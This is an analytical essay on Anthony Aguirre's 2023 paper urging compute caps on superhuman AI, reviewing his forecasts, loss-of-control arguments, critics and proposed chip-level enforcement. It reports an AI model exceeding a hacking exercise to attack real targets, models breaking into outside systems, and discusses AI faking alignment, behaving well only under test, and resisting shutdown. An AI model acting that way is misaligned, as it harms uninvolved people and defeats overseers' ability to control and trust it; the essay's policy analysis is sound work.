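# Anthony Aguirre's "Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future" (2023)

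## The paper, its argument in outline, and its claim that a threshold was near

"Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future" is an essay on AI policy that the American cosmologist Anthony Aguirre posted online in November 2023. Aguirre argues that humanity should choose not to build AI that beats human experts at nearly everything, and that governments should enforce that choice by capping the computation used to train and run AI systems. He revised the essay three times and retitled the last revision, from March 2025, "Keep the Future Human". The first version (the 2023 paper) set out the argument and gave figures for it.

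Aguirre received a doctorate in astronomy from Harvard in 2000 and has worked on the early universe, black holes and the foundations of quantum mechanics, mostly at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and is now its chief executive. In 2015 he co-founded Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probabilities of future events, and he relies on its forecasts in the 2023 paper. He says in the acknowledgements that the opinions are his own and not the institute's official position.

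The Future of Life Institute had already asked for something milder. Its open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. The technology news site The Decoder reported that they included Elon Musk, the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio and the language-model critic Gary Marcus. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not want a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

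The labs did not pause, and eight months later Aguirre asked for a limit with no end date. It would stay in force until someone could give strong safety guarantees and the world had held a real discussion about going further. His last line on whether to build superhuman AI is "Not now, perhaps not ever."

### The argument in six steps

Aguirre uses "general-purpose AI" to mean AI that can do many kinds of task, including some it was not specifically trained for. The term covers GPT-4 but not a chess program. Superhuman general-purpose AI, or SGPAI, is better than human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Gate is his name for the line between systems roughly at the level of the best ones in 2023, which are "inside", and systems significantly beyond them, which are "outside".

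Aguirre draws the line in units of computation. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Developers use computation to create a model (training) and then to run it (inference). Aguirre gives the total computation used in training in yottaFLOP (10^24 FLOP) and the speed at which a model runs in petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP per second).

The argument then goes as follows.

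1. AI at the level of human experts, and SGPAI soon after it, may be only a few years away.
2. Systems outside the Gate would put humanity at grave risk. The harms run from mass unemployment and extreme concentration of power to permanent loss of human control, for which Aguirre gives four separate reasons.
3. People can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI that stays inside the Gate.
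4. Many of the extra benefits that enthusiasts expect from SGPAI are technologies with huge dangers of their own. Any that are worth having can wait until the systems are safe, preferably provably so.
5. AI inside the Gate will still bring fraud, propaganda, job losses and manipulation, but decent institutions can probably manage these.
6. Governments can actually close the Gate, because the most capable AI depends on scarce, expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

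Most of this argument does not depend on when SGPAI arrives. If SGPAI would be uncontrollable, that is true whether it arrives in 2028 or 2090. But the first step makes the argument urgent, because someone who expects SGPAI in 2090 could accept all the other steps and still see no reason for a global cap now.

### Why Aguirre thought the threshold was near

Part of the case is the observation that by 2023 general-purpose systems already performed as well as many people on a broad range of intellectual tasks, though generally not as well as the best people. The rest concerns how these systems are developed, which Aguirre, a physicist, describes as a positive feedback cycle with no significant damping. Each success attracts more money, talent and competitors, which lead to larger systems. AI also helps to build AI by writing code, laying out chips and finding faster algorithms. In 2023 humans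 still drove most of this cycle, but Aguirre expected them to hand over more of it to AI with each generation.

Aguirre sees only a short step from expert-level AI to systems far beyond it. An operator with one expert-level system can run a great many copies at high speed, and the copies can share what they learn far more efficiently than people do. This is an extrapolation, and it depends on the claim about damping. If returns to computation fall off sharply, or some missing ability needs an idea that nobody has, the loop stalls before it reaches the Gate.

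Aguirre suggests that the threshold between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them may lie at 10^25 FLOP, or 10 yottaFLOP. He gets this number by rounding the compute used to train GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by an outside estimate, as OpenAI has not published a figure.

For speed he starts from 560 teraFLOP, or 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP, as the cost of producing one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model emits at each step. At 7 tokens per second, around five English words, that comes to

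5.6 × 10^14 × 7 ≈ 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

He then cross-checks these estimates. A system running at 10^16 FLOP/s, the estimated speed of a human mind, would perform about 10^25 FLOP in thirty years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds), the same as the figure for training GPT-4. Since raising and educating a human expert takes about thirty years, the estimates seem consistent.

These figures are very rough, and the speed estimate probably contains an error. By a common rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one. At 560 teraFLOP per token produced, all the computation used to train GPT-4 would have been enough for only about 12 billion tokens, and OpenAI had trained the much smaller GPT-3 on 300 billion. At 560 gigaFLOP, it would have been enough for 12 trillion, which is believable for GPT-4. So the figure for computation per token looks a thousand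 times too high. The corrected speed is about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and thirty years at that rate yields less than 10^22 FLOP, thousands of times less than the training figure.

The cross-check is therefore wrong about GPT-4. It may still be informative about people, since 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s falls within the very wide range of published guesses about the human brain. But the speed limit Aguirre goes on to consider, 10^16 FLOP/s, would be about 2,500 times what GPT-4 needed to write for one user, rather than slightly above it as he supposed.

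The training figure does not have this problem, but its weakness is that it rests on one model. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and was roughly competitive with humans, so a system trained with that much computation can reach that level. We can't infer from this how much more computation a superhuman system would need, or whether it would need something other than computation.

### The forecasts, three years on

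Aguirre's main forecast is that dangerously powerful digital minds will arrive "in years, not decades" unless the course changes. The 2023 paper cites Metaculus forecasts, which give a range of 2025 to 2031 for a weak form of general intelligence, 2026 to 2039 for a strong form, and an 80% chance of parity between humans and machines by 2040.

He very likely wrote some of these tests himself, since at least two of the questions carry the user name Anthony. The older one, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), describes a two-hour exam in which three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and to graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from top universities. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* uses the same test for a betting market with an earlier deadline. *When will the first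 weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has a less demanding test. One system must handle a set of tasks within reach of a typical college graduate, including, as The Decoder described them in 2023, the mathematics part of the SAT and all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

None of the three had resolved when last checked. Metaculus gave these figures for the two dated questions in the second half of 2026, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets:

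| Question | Cited in the 2023 paper | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak general AI | 2025 to 2031 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Strong general AI | 2026 to 2039 | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Parity before 2040 | 80% | 96% (November 2025) |

Both central dates fall well inside the ranges that Aguirre quoted. He was wise to quote ranges, because the central dates have moved. In mid-2023, according to The Decoder, the central date for weak general AI was January 2026, which has now passed. The central date for the strong question has instead moved earlier, by more than two and a half years since October 2025, when it was June 2033.

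The weak question is now a poor guide to whether AI can do an expert's job, because it depends on a 1984 Atari game. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick judged that AI had met the question's three other requirements, in a post that Blockchain.News relayed in *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). However, he credited three different models, and the question requires a single system. The strong question requires too much for this purpose, because it includes a robot that can assemble a model car, which SGPAI as Aguirre defines it need not do.

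The forecast that comes closest to his own definition is also the least favourable to him. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of current predictions, sets out the definition used by LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters: AI that outdoes the top tenth of human professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In the spring of 2026 the panel's median date for this was 2050. That is decades, not years. (Lee contrasts it with the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction of "AGI 2027", which comes with no definition at all and so will be hard to mark right or wrong.)

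It would be reasonable to move the 2050 date a good deal closer, but rash to discard it. Forecasters of this kind have a bad recent record on AI capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. His own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 32% by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. AI had reached 94% by September. But Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The LEAP definition is about doing whole jobs at a competitive price, so it resembles what forecasters got right more than a mathematics benchmark does.

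### The missing ability that turned up

Aguirre also wrote in the 2023 paper that no existing system could reason formally through many steps. This was the most concrete gap between those systems and SGPAI. It closed ten months later, in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Aguirre withdrew the statement in the version of the paper he posted that month.

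The same version has a table of capabilities that AI still needed, with his probabilities for what each would require. For reasoning, he gave 10% to scaling alone (the same methods with more computation and data), 85% to scaling plus techniques that researchers already knew, and 5% to something new. The 85% looks right, since reinforcement learning is an old technique and adding it to large language models produced the reasoning models. He deserves only modest credit for the forecast, because o1-preview had already shown the direction of progress when he wrote the numbers down.

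AI has since gone well past the gap Aguirre described. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In mathematics, at least, AI is outside the Gate. But SGPAI covers nearly all intellectual tasks, and the flat employment figures are some evidence that AI cannot yet take over most of them, although firms are also slow to adopt things that work.

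### The sceptics

Aguirre names two critics who thought all this unlikely. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had argued for years that language models pick up the statistics of text without reliably understanding what the text is about. The models do well close to their training data but fail in strange ways further from it, inventing facts and losing track of an argument. On this view, a bigger model makes fewer such errors but still makes them, so scaling stalls some way short of human expertise.

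François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished skill from intelligence. A system can become skilled at a task with enough training data, but its intelligence is how efficiently it learns a skill it was not prepared for. Chollet thought language models were very weak at this kind of learning. He built a test, ARC, from small visual puzzles that each follow a new rule. People found the puzzles easy, but the models of the time did poorly on them. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the whole field into language models, a remark that *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) recirculated this October. If Chollet was right, the 10^25 FLOP used for GPT-4 did not mark a boundary, because GPT-4's approach did not lead to the Gate.

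The two had a point about scaling alone, which Aguirre more or less concedes with his own 10%. But the evidence has gone against them on how long the missing ingredient would take to find, and on whether it would work on top of a language model. Chollet's foundation has since moved on to a third, harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, at a cost of $26,000. That is far from the failure Chollet's argument would suggest, though a person would play the games for much less money. Chollet himself had shifted somewhat by the end of 2024, when he called the ARC results of OpenAI's o3 model a real advance in adapting to new tasks but denied that o3 was general intelligence.

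Marcus has changed his view less. Todd recalls that when the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted the mathematical breakthroughs in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that he told a conference in Dubai in December 2026 that present systems still lack reliability and deep understanding, and that general intelligence will not arrive in 2027. His complaint about reliability is serious, since an AI whose work is brilliant one day and wrong the next cannot replace an expert. But ruling out 2027 is a much weaker claim than saying that AI is hitting a wall, and it is compatible with Aguirre's "years, not decades".

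Marcus supports regulation despite his doubts about the date. He signed the March 2023 letter, and in a September 2026 PBS News interview, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, he argued that the companies cannot be left to police themselves.

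## Whether superhuman AI could be controlled, and who would hold the power

The feedback loop that leads Aguirre to expect superhuman AI soon also gets harder to stop the longer it runs, which is part of why he expects people to lose control of the AI. A company that has spent billions on a system will want to use it, others will want to steal it, and nobody can recall copies once they have spread. In the September revision of *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) therefore rejects building a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is safe.

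METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has provided some outside evidence about this loop at one company. It got unusual access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to see how much AI was speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, which is how a company in Aguirre's race would behave. The public evidence doesn't settle whether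 the loop is running away.

### Four ways to lose control

Aguirre describes four ways in which people could lose control, and arranges them so that each assumes a solution to the one before.

Nobody knows how to make an AI system care about what people want. Developers reward a model for good behaviour during training, but a model that only acts as if it cares would earn the same rewards as one that does. In the March 2025 revision, Aguirre compares this pretence to that of psychopaths, who may know perfectly well what other people consider wrong. Even a system with a harmless goal, such as reducing pollution, could be hard to control, because acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.

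Even a truly benevolent system would sometimes have to disobey, because people sometimes ask for terrible things. Chatbots already refuse to help people mix poisons, and most of us are glad they do. But a system that overrules its owner for good reasons is not under its owner's control, and an owner who is much less intelligent than the system can't easily tell good reasons from bad ones. So no machine can be both totally obedient and totally benevolent. This matters less than it seems to, because few people need either in full. A hospital controls its doctors well enough even though they may refuse some orders. A system that refused only a short, public list of requests and always accepted shutdown would count as controlled for most purposes.

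Even if a superhuman system obeys every order and nobody seizes power, people may stop giving orders that mean anything. A chief executive whose competitors use superhuman advisers has to use one too, and the advice is so consistently good that the executive ends up simply approving it. By the time people want the decisions back, they can no longer follow how the system reaches them, and a firm or an army that took them back would lose to one that didn't.

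Aguirre argues that even if people kept firm control of a perfectly obedient system, its owner would be a threat to everyone else. He asks what the Chinese government would think if the United States seemed about to get such a system, and what the US government would think if OpenAI did. Each government would have every reason to steal or destroy it, and he knows of no institution that could house it without inviting attack.

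### Who would hold the power

Aguirre expects power to concentrate well before anyone attacks a data centre. If a few private firms own systems that can do most intellectual work, much of the money that now goes to employees will go to those firms, and political influence will follow. In the 2025 revision, he suggests that they could become more powerful than nation states and answer to nobody. He also thinks many of them want this. He lists nine benefits that enthusiasts hope to get from superhuman AI, then adds power as a tenth that they leave out. In his view, each competitor believes it would be the best one to hold that power.

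Aguirre sees three possible endings to the struggle over an obedient system: the world is in ruins, several hostile parties have such systems or are racing for them again, or one group has used its AI to take over the rest. He concludes from this that competition and human control cannot stably coexist, because competitors keep delegating more to their machines. To end the competition, either one group would have to seize power, which he thinks would almost certainly mean war, or the rivals would have to create a lasting institution to hold the AI jointly, and no such institution exists or is in sight.

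The ending in which many parties have obedient systems does not by itself involve a loss of control. By this stage Aguirre has granted, for the sake of argument, that people can keep hold of their decisions. A world of hostile powers with obedient superhuman AI would be frightening, as a world of hostile powers with nuclear weapons is, but people would still be running it. To argue that they would lose control, he has to bring back the pressure to delegate, which he had just set aside. (He also counts a world thrown into chaos by war as "out of control", which is reasonable but is a different sense of the phrase.) The pressure to delegate is probably real. If so, his argument depends mostly on that pressure, and the scenario of theft and attack mainly adds a risk of war.

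The three endings also leave out deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a version in which states don't bid for AI dominance because they should expect rivals to sabotage the project. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat is credible because strong AI might undo nuclear deterrence, which gives a country a powerful motive to act before a rival gets it. Aguirre answers in the 2025 revision that sabotage might start small but could stop only when the parties had lost the ability to race or to attack. This overlooks that a threat can work for decades without anyone carrying it out. A better objection is that deterrence works badly when neither side knows how close the other is to strong AI, and training runs are harder to count than missiles.

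Aguirre calls a negotiated balance unlikely but doesn't rule it out. In a 2024 footnote, he allows that people might control superhuman AI if they solved the technical problem and agreed on who would control it. His own plan needs much of the same cooperation, because rival powers would have to accept a limit on computation and check that the others kept to it. Critics object that whoever enforced the limit would also hold a dangerous amount of power. Governments that could agree on and enforce a limit might also manage a joint project. The joint project would be harder, though, because every partner would be tempted to seize the resulting system, whereas under a limit there would be no such system to seize.

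### Ashby's law, the fern and the slow chief executive

In September 2024 Aguirre added an argument that people could not control a superintelligence even in principle. It rests on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Variety here is the number of different states that something can be in. Ashby considered a controller that answers disturbances from its surroundings and tries to keep the outcome steady. In the simplest case the law is

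number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Aguirre says that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. For example, a controller with 10 responses to 1,000 disturbances must use at least one response for 100 or more of them, so it gets at least 100 different outcomes. People have far too few knobs and dials to control a superintelligence. Aguirre compares people to a fern trying to control General Motors, and says the fern would fail even if the company's bylaws required everyone to do what it wanted. He says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but admits in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

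The formula holds only if the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes, a condition the gloss leaves out. An off switch breaks this condition because it leads to the same outcome whatever the machine was doing. More generally, a controller that cares about only a few outcomes doesn't need to match everything the machine can do. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. On their account, a controller needs only enough variety to deal with the disturbances that get in the way of its goal. A heating system has to cope with a blizzard, but it can ignore most other changes in the weather. They add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a delivery company sets rules and bonuses for its drivers instead of steering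 the trucks itself.

People can also use machines to control machines. A mathematician who can't follow a superhuman AI's proof can still have a small, simple program check every step. This works well because mathematics has an exact standard of correctness, which running an economy lacks.

Aguirre has a good reply to longer chains of helpers. In the 2025 revision, the fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up through college graduates and managers to the head of General Motors. Each step seems to work, but the fern gets what it wants only to the extent that the people at the top care about ferns. Chin and colleagues in effect accept this, since they require every helper's goals to be sufficiently aligned with those of whoever is in charge. The off switch has a similar weakness, because it is useful only if the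 system lets people press it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally define an agent that follows shutdown instructions without improperly influencing the person who gives them, and prove that such an agent would leave its users' autonomy intact and avoid harming them. That makes obedience to shutdown a coherent aim, but it doesn't show how to train a superhuman system to meet the definition. Ashby's law therefore doesn't prove what Aguirre needs, and the dispute returns to his original question of whether the machines would care about people or obey them.

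The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose later book Aguirre cites, argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Part of his case is that nobody can show certain kinds of system to be safe 100% of the time, but no aircraft meets that standard either. A demand for certainty is easier to defend when one failure could be permanent, but then the argument is about how much risk to accept rather than whether control is impossible.

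In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre calls control meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. This is a more useful test than counting knobs and dials, because a developer could try to pass it. Aguirre then imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400, or ten working weeks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who found the analogy "quite persuasive", describes in *Import AI 435* (2025) how the staff mean well but can't wait, so they find ways to work around the boss.

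The comparison to an executive is persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone being malicious. Its weakness is that the executive could order everyone to slow down. Aguirre would answer that a slow company loses to a fast one, which relies on competition, one of the essay's three main arguments. He concedes that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers built it from formally verified parts with extreme care and extended its abilities gradually. To do that, they would have to reverse nearly everything they do now.

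*Control Inversion* mainly argues that as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, it will grant people less power and absorb more of it. On this view, the first developer to reach superintelligence would soon lose control of it, so being first would only determine who released it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, locates the danger in the raw power that superintelligence would confer, including cheaper ways to create dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. The two views are compatible if the power comes first and the loss of control later. But if Nielsen is right, much of the danger would remain even if alignment were solved. He also argues that some alignment work hastens the danger by making AI more capable.

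### The case that people can stay in charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shares Aguirre's short timelines but draws the opposite conclusion. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that somebody will build superintelligence, so the United States and its allies should build it first, and by a wide margin. A developer with a lead of two years, rather than two months, can stop for months when something looks wrong. The leader could also offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race, which is another outcome missing from Aguirre's list. Aguirre replies in a 2024 footnote that the case for short timelines is compelling, but the case that the AI would stay under control, or that trying to win would avoid a destructive arms race, is much less so. He has found the weak point in Aschenbrenner's plan, because a rival that can see the lead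 growing has a strong reason to attack before it becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner's point about the size of the lead is still a good objection to democracies stopping alone, but Aguirre doesn't propose that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the picture Aguirre and Aschenbrenner share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, and point out that people decide how much of that power to give it. They would control capable systems with methods from other risky fields, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting access to what a task requires, none of which depends on solving alignment. Firms have selfish reasons to use these methods, since a system that ignores instructions is a bad product. There would also be time to learn from mistakes, because organisations take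 decades to absorb a new general-purpose technology. The flat employment figures so far support their view.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically turns into power. But it relies on people to set the limits properly, and in one 2026 test they didn't. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not reduce the attacks. Yet when asked separately, the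 model often said that such an attack would be harmful. That is uncomfortably close to Aguirre's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the institute has learned and no longer leaves internet access on by default. Such cases also seem to be rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate search by Anthropic of about 481 million transcripts, which found four in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems, and no others as serious. All four came from exercises in which the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. But only about 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of a connection that needed a closer look, so most of the 481 million provide little evidence of what a model does when it has the chance to break into an outside system.

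The leading developers mostly expect to solve alignment step by step, with AI doing much of the work. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, run it on a vast scale, and use it to align stronger systems. OpenAI dissolved the team behind this plan within a year, but the idea persisted. The approach is attractive because no single step is large. People only have to trust a system slightly better than the ones they already understand, checking research is often easier than doing it, and failures appear while the systems are still too weak to cause a disaster.

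The best evidence for this plan comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, without much loss of general ability. The best methods reduced all ten, and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in audits of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve the results. In 2023 this was only a hope, and Aguirre's complaint that the plan assumes its own conclusion now looks too strong for failures that can be measured. But the benchmarks measure behaviour, so a model that only acts as if it cared could also score better. And a 4.7-fold increase in model size covers only a small part of the distance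 to superhuman AI.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes the broader claim that severe hidden misalignment in its own models is very unlikely and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

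Safety that comes from lack of ability disappears as AI improves, so the low risk in 2026 is weak evidence against Aguirre. The hacking exercise is somewhat better evidence for him, because it shows that current training doesn't reliably produce restraint, though it doesn't show that no training could. It is hardest to learn from today's models how a system would behave if it could fool the people testing it. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and more tests of that kind won't reveal how it behaves otherwise. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment, along with the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

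## Whether limits on computation would work

If tests can't show that a superhuman system would stay under control, governments need a limit they can check without testing the system. Aguirre proposes limiting computation, and he gives the same three reasons in the 2023 paper and in *Keep the Future Human* (2025): the computation used in training is a good guide to a general-purpose system's capability, auditors can count it, and it requires scarce hardware, which he compares to enriched uranium. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the AI chips, and a handful of firms such as NVIDIA, AMD and Google design them.

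A few companies still control most AI computing power, but measuring it is difficult. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI models and chips, estimates that five companies held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A limit on computation has to specify numerical precision, because an AI chip can do up to ten times as many operations per second with short, imprecise numbers as with long ones. Aguirre would use 16-bit numbers, but he seems to apply this standard inconsistently. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips or about 100 of its newer B200s, yet at 16 bits a B200 is only two or three times as fast as an H100.

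### From a request to an off-switch

The 2023 plan has four stages. N yottaFLOP is the limit for training a model, and M petaFLOP/s is the limit for running one.

1. The US government asks every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop all new training runs above N indefinitely. Aguirre expects most to comply, with complaints, even if the request has no legal force.
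2. Within about a year, the US requires companies to register all training runs above N/100. Chip makers have to build in controls, so that any cluster of fast-linked chips capable of M petaFLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote custodian to go on computing. The custodian also reports how much computation its chips have done, and the government compares the total with the register.
3. The US, China and any other country that can make advanced chips negotiate a treaty and set up a UN agency. Members put the same requirements on their own chip makers, and export controls keep the best chips from countries that stay out.
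4. Chips now need the agency's permission too. The members agree on caps, which become law in each country, and the agency can enforce them by refusing permission. It may raise the caps if developers can show that larger systems are safe.

Caps on computation become binding only in the fourth stage. This order is sensible because no government would sign a treaty it couldn't check. The first stage is weaker, since American firms would stop before their rivals had agreed to anything. In September 2024, Aguirre added that the US should tell other countries it might lift the pause if they didn't follow.

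The custodian's power comes from a secret cryptographic key in each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the last revision, Aguirre (2025) lists what the custodian could do with this. It could locate a chip by timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. The custodian could also restrict which other chips a chip connects to, or license computation in small blocks, so that a system stops when the licence runs out. Apple's remote lock for stolen phones uses similar hardware, but phone thieves rarely take a chip apart in a laboratory, and a government that wanted to cheat could. Aguirre accepts that the security may need work.

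He argues that most computer users would notice nothing. A top gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, runs at 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so to reach a cap of 10 yottaFLOP it would need

10^25 ÷ (3.3 × 10^14) ≈ 3 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 960 years.

Aguirre says over 1,000 years, which is fair, since no card runs at full speed all the time. The card is also thirty times too slow to reach 10 petaFLOP/s, a much thinner margin. About ten H100s reach that speed, and a standard server holds eight, so a university laboratory with two servers would have needed a custodian's permission. The 2025 revision raises the threshold to 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, which fits much better with his claim that the plan would affect only large clusters.

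### The caps and their revisions

The 2023 paper leaves N and M open but uses 10 yottaFLOP and 10 petaFLOP/s in its argument. Later versions set specific values. The last column compares each training cap with Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any training run that Epoch AI knows of.

| Version | Training cap (FLOP) | Speed cap (FLOP/s) | Grok 4 against the training cap |
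|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (suggested) | 10^25 | 10^16 | 50 times over |
| September 2024 | 10^26 | 10^16 | 5 times over |
| March 2025 | 10^27 | 10^20 | half |

The newest models may well exceed the last cap too. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the trend has continued from Grok 4, the largest training runs passed 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2026 and are now near 5 × 10^27. Developers mostly keep the numbers secret, which will also make it hard to settle *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

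Aguirre's proposed training cap rose a hundredfold in sixteen months. The 2024 and 2025 caps both exceeded the compute used to train any model then known; by Epoch AI's count, the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3 in February 2025. Companies will accept a cap above their current models more easily than one below them, but a cap that keeps rising ahead of the models doesn't constrain them. By 2025, however, Aguirre wanted the cap mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and left lesser systems to liability and tiered regulation. He concedes that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to stop general AI that could do severe damage to society.

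The speed cap rose ten-thousandfold, from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, because models had begun to reason at length, which takes far more computation per answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each ARC puzzle. People solve these in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have to run at about 10^20 FLOP/s to match their speed. Under the old cap, a single puzzle would have taken it one to twelve days.

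That estimate is probably far too high. ARC Prize reported that o3 used about 57 million tokens per puzzle at its most expensive setting. If each token cost as much as one from GPT-4, at the corrected figure of 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP, a puzzle took about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and human pace would need 10^18 FLOP/s or so. Even with the right number, one speed limit can't suit both kinds of model. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a system could run 25 million copies of GPT-4, each writing at the pace of human thought. The limit would also age quickly, since Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. (Not all of this comes from using less computation.)

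### Better algorithms

A cap counts operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. Aguirre raises this objection himself. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take

10^25 ÷ 2.5^3 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

three years later. If the most capable systems improve as fast, he admits, a limit on computation won't stay useful for long.

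Language models seem to improve slightly faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain at about threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, though both probably rely on the same 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks instead for models that match an older model's test scores with less computation than any before them, and finds a somewhat higher rate than earlier work. At threefold a year, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 now takes about 4 × 10^23.

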